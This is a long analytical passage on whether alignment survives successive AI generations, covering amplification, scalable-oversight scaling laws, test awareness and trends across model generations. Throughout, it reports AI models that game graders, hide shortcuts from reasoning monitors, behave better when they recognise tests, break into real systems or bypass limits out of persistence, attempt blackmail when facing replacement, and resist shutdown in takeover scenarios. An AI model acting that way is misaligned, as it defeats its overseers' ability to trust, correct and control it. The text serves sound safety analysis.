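AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, learned in a similar way. Its network suggested moves, a search used them to look further ahead and find better ones, and training taught the network to predict what the search would choose. But as Yudkowsky pointed out, Go has exact rules for who wins, which keep the program aimed at winning. A personal assistant has no such rules, so each round of copying has to preserve its aims.

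Yudkowsky also doubted that amplification preserves alignment, because good people can each operate one part of a machine without any of them understanding what the machine does. He imagined agents that each work for one day, long enough to learn algebra, and must together invent an advanced optimisation method based on calculus. If they succeed by passing along notes that none of them understands, their good intentions don't control what the whole system does.

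Christiano agreed that aligned agents can jointly carry out an unaligned process. He hoped to start with agents that aren't optimising for anything harmful and to combine them in ways that don't introduce such optimisation. He thought the real disagreement was about whether people can break hard thinking into small parts and proposed testing this on simple tasks. Christiano and Amodei later described OpenAI's work on amplification as preliminary.

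Distillation can lose alignment too. A perfect imitation of a good person would be just as good, but Yudkowsky argued that an AI would have to be far more capable than the person to imitate them perfectly. Christiano accepted that he couldn't rely on perfect imitation. In Hubinger's version, the person and the model's copies therefore inspect each new model for signs of deception, as a team at least as strong as any the model learned to imitate. But the new model could become stronger than its teachers by finding a more compact way to do what they do, and Hubinger thinks it has to do this for the method to be competitive. Even a weaker model might escape detection if hiding deception is easier than finding it.

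### Knowledge that amplification may never reach

Christiano himself raised the problem that amplification could preserve alignment at every step and still fall behind other methods. For example, a model that predicts what Alice will say may build a detailed picture of what she is thinking, which developers can't check even though they can check its predictions about her words.

Christiano calls information *accessible* if people can check it, or if a model trained on things they can check would also report it correctly, and *inaccessible* otherwise. For the programmers' company, whether a program passes its tests is accessible, but whether its code will be hard to maintain may not be. A model could learn from millions of projects to predict this well, yet be unable to give any reason except that its predictions have usually been right.

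People working with copies of a model may never reach such knowledge by reasoning, and then distillation can't pass it on. A rival AI that directly pursues a measurable goal could still use it. Christiano compares people in this position to a company that makes every decision by running experiments on easily measured quantities. Such a company would let its code decay, use up its customers' goodwill and get into trouble with regulators.

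To compete safely, people need to know whether a plan will really leave them better off, whereas a dangerous AI needs only some long-term goal that it can measure progress toward and that gaining influence would help it reach.

Developers could ask the model for inaccessible facts and reward plausible, consistent answers. This would also reward a model that works out what its trainers will believe, as the human simulator did. Christiano concluded that neither amplification nor debate was likely to be a scalable solution by itself, though he considered amplification by far the best concrete strategy at the time.

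One of Christiano's suggested responses uses the step-by-step idea again. If weak models start out answering straightforwardly, and strategic answering is a distinct change, the model at one level might detect that change in its successor. He was wary of this approach because it seemed brittle and because people tend to become optimistic about such ideas before they can test them.

### What "aligned" has to include

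Premise 2 is false if "aligned" only means that a model is trying to do what its operator wants. Under Christiano's definition, such a model can still build an unaligned successor by mistake. The induction therefore works only if the model is also a competent judge of the next model. The next model must inherit both the good motives and this competence, and be able to judge a successor that is more capable still.

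Suppose models' skill at judging starts 50% above what the job requires, then grows by 10% per level while the required skill grows by 12%. The models would be good enough judges for 22 more levels and inadequate at the 23rd. Good results at the first 20 would have given a developer little reason to worry, although the developer could have predicted the failure by measuring the two growth rates.

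One critic of ALBA doubted that "aligned" has a meaning separate from capability. A reward might match human happiness in ordinary circumstances and in the few strange ones that people have thought of. A more capable agent can bring about circumstances that nobody considered, where the reward may be badly wrong, so training a stronger agent on the same reward doesn't reliably preserve alignment. The objection is serious for human values in general, but less so for egregious misalignment, which is a failure at any level of capability.

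### Small losses over many steps

In a mathematical induction, the step has no exceptions, so repeating it adds no risk. If each step instead has an independent 1% risk of failure, the chance that 50 steps all succeed is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. At 0.1% per step, it is about 95%. A 99% chance of success requires a risk of about 0.02% per step.

The failures might not be independent. Over 50 steps at 1% each, the total risk could range from 1%, if one shared flaw caused every failure, to 50%, if the failures never overlapped. A developer could also aim for a risk that halves at each step, like the shrinking tolerance in the definition of an aligned training procedure. But then the overseers would have to become more reliable even as the models they judge become more capable.

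Alignment can erode over a chain of models even if no single step looks like a failure. Suppose each model is 99% as honest as the one before, by some measure, and overseers accept any model that is more than 98% as honest as its predecessor. Every model passes, but after 50 steps only about 60% of the original honesty is left. Comparing each new model with the first one would reveal the drift, but overseers might not be able to make that comparison at high levels of capability.

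Premise 2 may also hold only for small gaps in capability. A developer can take smaller steps, but then there are more of them. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, turned this trade-off into a calculation. They treat oversight as a game between a weaker Guard and a stronger Houdini that tries to get past it, and give each player an Elo rating, as in chess. The Guard wins with probability

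1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)),

where H and G are the two players' ratings at the game. If the Guard wins, the stronger model it oversaw becomes trusted and serves as the Guard in the next game, against a Houdini that is stronger still.

For example, suppose that a Guard has a 600-point advantage over an equally capable Houdini, that both roles gain equally from capability, and that the developer wants to oversee a Houdini 1,000 points more capable than the first Guard. In a single step, oversight succeeds 9% of the time. With five equal steps, the Guard wins the game at each step 91% of the time, and the whole chain succeeds 62% of the time. With twenty equal steps, each step succeeds 96% of the time, but the whole chain succeeds only 44% of the time. Smaller steps eventually stop helping because the Guard loses about 3% of games even against an equally capable Houdini.

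### Tests of weaker AIs guarding against stronger ones

Engels and colleagues measured these ratings by having many language models play against each other in four games. In Backdoor Code, Houdini hides a fault in a Python program and the Guard has to spot it. In Debate, the Guard is the judge and chooses between two answers. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret killer. Wargames is a role-play in which an AI tries to escape from a fictional company and a monitor tries to stop it. They measured general capability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers.

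They then calculated how often oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 general points, using the best number of steps. The success rates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames, and they were lower for larger gaps. The Debate figure is less encouraging than it looks because a judge who guesses is right half the time.

As models became more capable, they improved faster as Guards than as Houdinis in every game except Backdoor Code. In that game, stronger Houdinis were more likely to write a fault that worked, but they were no better at hiding it.

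These numbers are poor estimates of the risk from real AI. Engels and colleagues measured only single steps, then estimated the odds for whole chains by multiplying probabilities as if the steps were independent. The games were simple, and the models were deceptive only because their prompts told them to be. A real developer could also test a model thousands of times and inspect its internals. The more useful result is that a chain's prospects depend on measurable slopes, which differ a lot from one task to another.

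### Training a model on its own answers

Some training methods already take their signal from the model itself. *Consistency training* teaches a model to be consistent, for example by giving the same answer to differently worded versions of a question. It needs few human labels, so developers could use it on tasks that people can't grade.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven kinds of consistency training on 108 deliberately misaligned models, which they made from open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The training reduced reward hacking (gaming a task's scoring) in 63% of runs and emergent misalignment in 72%. It reduced sycophancy in only 25% and usually made it worse. A sycophantic model in this test might agree with a user who thinks the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, when it is 6.

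The explanation may be that training for consistency strengthens whatever the model already does consistently. The sycophantic answers all followed the same pattern of validation and praise, while the reward hacks varied a lot. When Africa and Mani trained models on their own answers without selecting or revising them, sycophancy didn't increase. Ordinary post-training also protected against it. Sycophancy rose by 19.8 percentage points on average in the Llama base models but hardly changed in the instruction-tuned versions.

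Since all these models began with a fault, the experiment doesn't test whether the step preserves alignment in an aligned model. Africa and Mani point to earlier work in which consistency training reinforced good behaviour in ordinary models. Their own results suggest that the step may not correct mistakes. If it leaves a stable fault in place at one level, the fault could be stronger at the next. They didn't test scheming, but expect it to be a stable fault.

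The effects also seemed to change with model size. In the 70-billion-parameter models, the training eliminated emergent misalignment but increased reward hacking, which it had usually reduced in smaller models. This is weak evidence, because Africa and Mani ran only one seed at that size, but it suggests that a step tested on small models may not work the same way on large ones.

### Carlsmith's case for automating alignment research

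Developers can also ask an aligned model to work out how to align its successor. This is now the most practical form of the step-by-step argument, since AI systems already do some alignment research. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, thinks this approach has a real chance of working but could fail in many ways.

Carlsmith's main reason for trying to automate alignment research is that time may be short. Aligning a superintelligence may take a huge amount of work, and AI may greatly speed up the development of more capable AI. If alignment research still depends on people, who are slow and few, it probably won't keep up. He therefore wants developers to aim first for an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He calls this an "alignment MVP", after the business term "minimum viable product".

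Carlsmith argues that building an alignment MVP is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. If people could build the superintelligence alone, they could also build an MVP first and have it help with the rest. The MVP route might work even when people couldn't succeed alone. It also doesn't require them to hand over control, because they can keep checking the research and step in when they find a problem.

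This changes the induction, because each model may invent a new way to align the next. But a company can still write down one procedure in advance: "have the current model research how to align the next one, and check its work in the following way". Whether that procedure is aligned then depends mostly on the checking.

Carlsmith is most optimistic about research that people can check with experiments or mathematics. He is more worried about *conceptual research*, such as philosophy and forecasting the distant future, where people can judge an argument only by thinking about it and have a much weaker record of reaching agreement. AI assistants might help people judge such work, but Carlsmith doubts they could help an average online gig worker evaluate new research in string theory. He would automate the experimental work first, then use it to improve the methods for judging the rest.

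### AI systems that repair alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested the most easily checked part of this work. It covered ten problems that existing benchmarks measure, such as deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, trying each one on a small open model for about 30 minutes, and sharing the results. The agents weren't allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model, and methods that significantly reduced general ability were disqualified.

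The best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. They also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the problems, Chen and colleagues collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts.

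In these experiments a strong model repaired much weaker ones, whereas the induction requires a weaker model to align a stronger one. Chen and colleagues also tested this more relevant direction by asking Claude Sonnet 5 to create training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap on an automated behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The best solution used only about 2,400 training examples.

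Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a real example of premise 2. But the two models differed little in capability, scoring 156 and 158 on a general index. The early version had also already received some training relevant to alignment, and the audit covered only the ten known problems. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the improvements in their experiments persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

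### Choosing what to research

Researchers can't use benchmarks to determine which questions are worth studying. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can judge proposals for safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which the scores differed by at least two points and the judges felt strongly confident.

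The researchers' answers matched the test's an estimated 77% of the time, while those of the best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the time. With only 92 pairs, random guessing has a standard error of about five points, so even the best score was about two standard errors above chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Being good at other kinds of work therefore doesn't seem to guarantee good judgement about research.

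The test may underestimate both people and Fable 5. A reader commenting on *TASTE* calculated that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 did very little reasoning and couldn't search the web. People also found the task hard, and their preferences agreed only an estimated 53% of the time before discussion and without the filters for confidence and score gap. If experts can barely agree on which research is promising, developers will struggle to train a model to judge it or to notice when a model judges it badly.

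### Researchers that might scheme

Checking a model's finished research can show whether it is good, but not what the model held back. Carlsmith worries that a scheming AI could sabotage its research or deliberately work below its ability. Developers might find that scheming doesn't arise in the models they want to use, or learn to detect and prevent it. They might also try to get good research out of a scheming model, which Carlsmith finds quite scary because they would have to rely heavily on their ability to judge the output.

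Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents copied a benchmark's format or tried to get a forbidden plan past the reviewer by disguising it. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

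Even an honest AI researcher may not have enough time. The agents could try so many ideas because each one took half an hour to train and could be scored on existing benchmarks. Some failures may appear only when a model works alone for days, and researchers might need many such runs to see them. Chen and colleagues expect alignment research to progress more slowly than capability research in those cases, because capability researchers get feedback more easily. Carlsmith thinks developers may therefore have to hold back more capable models while alignment work catches up, even after they build an alignment MVP.

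## What tests on current models show about every scale

Most of the evidence about any alignment method comes from tests on existing models. A bad result can refute the claim that a method works at every scale. If a company says its recipe produces honest models at every size, but the recipe repeatedly produces dishonest ones at one size, the claim is false even if its models at every other size are honest. A single bad model is weaker evidence, because companies rarely train their largest model twice and so often can't tell whether the recipe or an unlucky random seed caused the result.

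A good result supports the claim only for the conditions that the tests covered. Passing 300 of Kalai's simulated worlds, for example, limits the failure rate only for models of the size tested. The number of agents running together also matters. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind gave 71 mathematical conjectures to a group of 100 Gemini agents and told them not to cheat. One agent found a way to exploit the grader, and the trick spread in 27 minutes, which testing the agents one at a time would have missed. In the end 14% of the agents cheated, and about a quarter reported the cheating.

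A trend may support a prediction beyond the range tested, but only if its cause persists. A child who is 110 cm tall at five and 140 cm at ten has grown 6 cm a year. At that rate, the child would be 3.2 metres tall at forty. The prediction fails even though the measurements are correct, because people stop growing. Similarly, if the company that sells programming assistants finds that its medium model cheats less than its small one, it needs to know why before it can expect the large model to cheat even less.

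### Two early studies of model size

Askell and colleagues at Anthropic looked for such trends in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They called an assistant aligned if it was helpful, honest and harmless, which defines alignment by behaviour, not motives. They trained models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, then gave each model requests paired with two answers, one good and one bad by this definition, and measured which answer it associated more strongly with the request.

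Askell and colleagues found that larger models favoured the good answers more, even without any alignment training. A prompt containing 14 sample conversations with a well-behaved assistant improved the results, and improved them more for larger models. Training a model to behave as if it had the prompt worked about as well. In a programming test, the prompt greatly lowered the small models' scores but didn't hurt the large ones. It slightly lowered scores on a test of language comprehension.

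This was good for competitiveness, since the drawbacks of alignment seemed to shrink as models grew. The likely reason is that larger models are better at predicting what a helpful assistant would write, and they should keep getting better at it with scale. But a scheming model would also do well on this test, and would do better as it became more capable.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied a less encouraging trend, in which a language model's answers get worse when it is optimised too strongly against a reward model's score. Gao and colleagues used one large reward model in place of human judges, because asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much. They then trained smaller reward models on its judgements and optimised language models against the smaller ones.

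The simplest way to optimise is to write n answers and keep the one with the highest score. If d measures how far this moves the model from its starting point, with d² = log n − (n − 1)/n, the improvement according to the stand-in was close to

d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. For reinforcement learning the formula was d(α − β log d). Both rise at first and later fall, while the smaller reward model's own score keeps rising. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, for example, the first formula gives:

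| Answers to choose from | Improvement according to the stand-in |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 0.81 |

Choosing from more answers improves the result up to about 150 answers, but choosing from 10,000 is slightly worse than choosing from ten. A tester who stopped at 100 would have seen only improvement.

Larger reward models did better, and α and β changed smoothly and predictably with reward model size. Making the language model larger didn't noticeably worsen the problem, though Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes.

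This is better evidence about a method than most tests provide, because the study changed one part of the recipe at a time. The cause of the result should also persist, since more optimisation will keep finding the differences between a measure and the thing it measures unless the measure improves as well. The exact formulas are less certain to carry over, because the stand-in for people was a neural network, and people may make different mistakes. The study also doesn't cover models that deceive their developers on purpose.

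### Errors on longer and harder tasks

More recent work asks what kind of mistakes capable models make. Suppose a model answers a question wrongly in 60 of 100 attempts. It may choose the same wrong answer every time, or scatter its errors among several. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate these cases with a standard formula,

error = bias² + variance,

where bias is the consistent part of the error and variance the inconsistent part. They call variance's share of the total "error-incoherence". A model that consistently pursued a wrong goal would have a low share.

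Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. In every setting, errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Question difficulty explains only part of this, because among attempts at the same question, the long ones were about as accurate as the short ones but their errors were much less consistent.

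The effect of model size was mixed. Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, larger models were more accurate on all groups of questions. Their errors became more consistent on easy questions but stayed about as inconsistent or became more so on the hardest ones, though this last trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small networks learned to imitate a program that searches step by step for the minimum of a function. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

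Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI will probably fail in ways more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. That would be a reason to worry less about egregious misalignment, but their measurements give the conclusion only limited support. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while both bias and variance fall. If bias² falls from 6 to 1 and variance from 4 to 3, error-incoherence rises from 40% to 75%. It is also weak evidence about which kind of error does more harm.

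A bigger limitation is that the tasks had correct answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe the models' training objectives were roughly right for those tasks. They worry that bias would dominate if the objective were badly specified, because a more capable model pursues the wrong objective more exactly. The reward button fails in this way. A scheming model that answered the test questions correctly would add neither bias nor variance to these results.

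The distinction is still useful to a developer because averaging repeated attempts reduces variance but not bias. With 32 independent attempts, the variance falls to about a thirty-second of its original size. An agent that acts in the world often can't average repeated attempts, because it can't undo its actions and start again.

### Falling rates of known misbehaviour

Developers' tests of successive models show some large improvements. In 2025, Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 in a simulated company where it faced replacement or a conflict between its goals. The model attempted blackmail or similar misconduct in up to 96% of scenarios, according to The Jerusalem Post. Anthropic later traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that the company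 considers the problem fully removed from newer models.

Removing the behaviour from that test didn't remove similar behaviour elsewhere. In later case studies, Anthropic describes agents that altered records, hid a change to a program's code or mislabelled a transcript. A famous test is also an easy target for further training. Even if a company never trains on the test, it may keep revising its training procedure until the score improves. The company is then optimising against the test, much as Gao and colleagues optimised models against a reward model, and the score may improve more than the behaviour does.

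A second test can show how far an improvement extends. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model's total failure rate on one measure of reckless behaviour was 0.8%, compared with 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. The system card also reports that in programming sessions where testers wrote the beginning of the model's output, Mythos Preview acted destructively 18–25% of the time, compared with 40–48% for Opus 4.6. The two comparisons use different older models, but the results suggest that Mythos Preview is much less likely than its predecessors to start a destructive course of action, and only somewhat better at abandoning one.

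Models from different companies differ as much as models from different generations. *Google Gemini 3.8 Flash triche dans les tâches quotidiennes* reports that Gray Swan, an AI security company, ranked 20 models by how often they took a shortcut to a high score instead of doing the task as intended. The rates ran from 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash to 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a finding that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

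These figures count against the idea that more capable models must cheat more on ordinary tasks. They don't show that greater capability makes models more honest, because companies also use different training methods. Progress within one company isn't always steady either. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 on Anthropic's own audit. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, but in rare cases tried to game its grading during training.

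### A penalty on written reasoning

Developers read models' written reasoning to look for cheating. In October 2026, Google disclosed a small training run, not part of any production model, that had made this evidence misleading. A penalty for taking shortcuts was also accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026). Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

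Over the run, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that usually indicate cheating became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer who monitored only the words associated with cheating would have thought the penalty was working.

The two increases compound. If there were 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 were undisclosed. A 26% rise would bring the total to 126, with about 46 undisclosed, roughly four times as many as before. This calculation is rough because not all the suspicious features are confirmed shortcuts, but it shows how a developer could record a large gain while the problem grew and became harder to see.

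In a similar Google run where the penalty couldn't reach the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often throughout. The penalty is therefore the probable cause of the silence, which makes this evidence about a training method and not just about one odd model. The cause seems likely to persist at larger scales too, because a model penalised for writing about cheating can improve its score either by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it. Google describes only a small run, so how strongly a larger model would respond is unknown. Dragan and Popa give the case as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

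Other companies can make the same mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company accidentally trained on models' written reasoning in a fraction of its training runs, because of errors in the code that set up the tasks. A decline in openly stated bad intentions between generations could therefore have an innocent cause or a worrying one. Developers may also lack the test they need when a model comes out. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling its written reasoning, but nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark for that ability didn't exist yet.

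### Unintended actions on real systems

Models sometimes misbehave in ways their developers discover only afterwards. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases from 2026 in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found these three but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

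To estimate a failure rate from the four incidents, Anthropic would have to divide by the number of real opportunities to break into a website, rather than by all 481 million transcripts. An AI can't break into a real website without internet access, and the first stage of the scan flagged signs of access in only 9.2 million transcripts. Many of those probably offered little temptation, and real opportunities are much harder to count than transcripts. Even with that count, the rate would apply only to the tasks that happened to be in the transcripts.

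In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported further incidents in a wider range of work. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get round limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

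In most of these cases, Claude couldn't finish a task as instructed and worked around the restriction instead of stopping, which Anthropic calls "persistence". A Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), adds that clearer instructions might have prevented some failures, but that Anthropic expects ambiguous tasks in everyday use. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

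The October cases refute any claim that this recipe always produces models that respect restrictions. They don't refute a narrower claim about egregious misalignment, because working around a paywall is a much milder failure. They also don't show which part of the recipe is responsible. Reinforcement learning that rewards finished tasks might teach persistence, but so might many other things.

Anthropic's August post comes closer to an answer. The company suspected that flawed training tasks, which a model can pass only or most easily by cheating, contribute a lot to misalignment, so it trained an Opus-class model on 80 real tasks that it knew were open to cheating. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and attack other systems. It would also tamper with its own reward and give advice on making biological weapons if that satisfied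 a grader. In the cybersecurity simulations, the same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did nothing as bad.

The comparison starts with one model and changes what it trains on, so it is evidence about the training method. Training with many flawed tasks can produce dangerous behaviour well beyond those tasks, much as training on insecure code can produce emergent misalignment. This doesn't show that training with fewer flawed tasks is safe at every scale. Anthropic says that some flawed tasks still get past its checks, and a more capable model might find ways to cheat on tasks that look sound to everyone else.

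### Doubts about unreleased models

Public tests mostly cover models that companies chose to release. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who say that many employees at the two companies no longer think it is safe to release their strongest internal models. The sources say these models were difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees think the problem has a technical solution, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

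In the replies Mills reports, the companies don't deny that there is a problem. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own detriment.

The article gives no failure rates and doesn't name its sources, so outsiders can't check how widespread the failures are. A model may be hard to contain because it misbehaves more often, or because it is more capable on the rare occasions when it does misbehave. The staff's doubts are therefore weak evidence about how a training recipe affects a model's motives, but better evidence that the companies' safeguards may not keep up with their models.

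The report also gives a reason why falling rates of misbehaviour in released models may not mean that the training recipe is becoming more reliable. Suppose nine in ten of a company's models are good enough to release at one level of capability, but only five in ten at the next. If the company's checks work, every released model will look equally good, even though the recipe has become much less reliable. Judging the recipe requires the results for the rejected models too.

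### Models that recognise tests

A test result is also less informative if the model can tell that it is in a test. Let f be how often a model misbehaves when it thinks a situation is real, and q the chance that it recognises a test. If it always behaves well in tests that it recognises, testers will observe a failure rate of

(1 − q)f.

Suppose two successive models both misbehave in 10% of situations they think are real and in none they recognise as tests. The older model recognises half of all tests and the newer one recognises 95%. The misbehaviour rate measured in tests falls from 5% to 0.5%, and the developer reports a tenfold improvement even though the models behave the same in situations they think are real.

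In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to tell tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Given a random test and a random real conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

There is evidence that recognising a test can change what a model does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions, such as lying or secretly withholding information. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the trained model also wrote more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test. When the researchers altered this reasoning, a model was less likely to act covertly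 if it believed it was being tested than if it didn't. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

Reading a model's reasoning gives only a minimum estimate of how often it recognises tests, because the model may not write its suspicions down. Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models in 2026 have sometimes hidden their reasoning entirely or written a misleading version to satisfy monitors. If so, a fall in the number of models that mention tests wouldn't show that fewer models recognise them.

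A model can behave worse when it wrongly believes it is being tested. In the four break-ins, testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the setup connected it to the real internet. Anthropic's preliminary view was that the models may have explained away signs that the systems were real. A model that treats tests as harmless exercises could therefore look more dangerous in a simulation than in ordinary work, and become dangerous when it mistakes ordinary work for a simulation. Developers can't correct for this just by assuming that every test result is too optimistic.

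### Changes in the recipe

Companies also change their training recipes between models, which weakens the evidence from trends across generations. Anthropic has described its changes in unusual detail. In February 2026, it discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview after the model began leaving notes for a "reviewer" that didn't exist and adding needless caveats to earn a reward for honesty. In April, it stopped all changes to its production training tasks for about a month, flagged over 10% of the tasks for problems, and rebuilt its system for reviewing them. It had already been replacing its monitoring tools with each generation. Comparing Mythos Preview with a later model therefore mixes the effects of greater capability with the effects of better tasks.

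These effects can pull in opposite directions. Suppose that, at the programmers' company, ten times more computing power doubles how often a model cheats, while a new set of repaired training tasks cuts cheating to a quarter:

| | Small model | Medium model |
|---|---|---|
| Old recipe | 10% | 20% |
| New recipe | 2.5% | 5% |

The company trained the small model with the old recipe and the medium model with the new one, so it sees cheating fall from 10% to 5%. It might conclude that larger models behave better. If it then trains the large model without another equally good round of repairs, cheating will go back up to 10%.

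The company could discover its mistake cheaply by training another small model with the new recipe. That model would cheat 2.5% of the time, and comparing it with the medium model would show that cheating increases with size. Askell and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they trained the same sort of model at many sizes. The method works only for failures that small models are capable of. If a small model can't manage a project for a week, testing it won't show how the recipe affects behaviour on week-long projects.

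Even models that a company releases as one family may not share a training procedure. The Qwen3 models have similar architectures, but Alibaba trained most of the smaller ones to copy larger ones, so Hägele and colleagues' comparison of sizes doesn't isolate the effect of size. *PolyPythias* offers much cleaner comparisons, but only for very small models.

If we instead count a company's way of repairing its recipe as part of the training procedure, falling rates of misbehaviour are evidence that the procedure works. But the procedure's record would have to include how much effort the repairs took. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could check them, and people sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automated monitors. The month-long pause let the company catch up. To meet Christiano's standard, it would also need to predict how much more checking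 the next increase in scale will require.

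## Whether methods fail gradually or suddenly

A company can predict how much checking its next model will need only if its alignment methods keep working roughly as they have so far. If a method gets worse gradually as models become more capable, developers can notice the decline and repair the method before it does much harm. They could then keep models aligned at every scale by using each method for the next few models while they look for its successor. If a method works up to some level of capability and then breaks, good results below that level are poor evidence about models above it.

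### The sharp left turn

The best-known prediction of a sudden break is the "sharp left turn", which Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expects that at some point an AI's abilities will start to carry over to fields far from its training, such as bioengineering and psychology, but its alignment won't. His argument has three steps:

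1. Many different tasks teach a model the same lessons about thinking accurately and planning well, so enough training pulls it towards general competence.
2. Nothing comparable pulls its goals towards the developers' goals, because a good planner can pursue almost anything.
3. A competent planner has reasons to override the habits that developers trained into it. Whatever it wants, for example, a shutdown would get in the way.

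Soares imagines a team called OpenMind that trains an AI in video games and simulations. The AI learns to follow objectives given in plain English, to let certain characters remove it from a game, and not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft. It also answers moral questions correctly, and the team decides alignment was easy. Then the AI becomes much more general. The training that stopped it from assuming bad outcomes are unlikely still works, because accurate beliefs help with any goal, but the training to accept removal fails, because staying in operation helps with almost any goal.

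Soares's main evidence is human evolution. Once people could reason abstractly, they could have set out to have as many children as possible, but they invented condoms instead. The analogy is limited because, as he acknowledges, developers can foresee the problem and adjust their training, which natural selection could not.

The prediction is also hard to test because Soares expects early models to do increasingly well on alignment tests before the break. He says he could change his mind given a technical understanding of intelligence, or if a model passed certain capability thresholds without a break, but he can't specify those thresholds in advance. Byrnes, in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. He attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise AI.

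### An attempt that nobody can rehearse

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a case that doesn't require capability to jump. Its online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Past some level of capability, an AI or a group of AIs could succeed in taking over and killing everyone.
2. An AI below that level has no such option, so developers can't safely observe what it would do with one.
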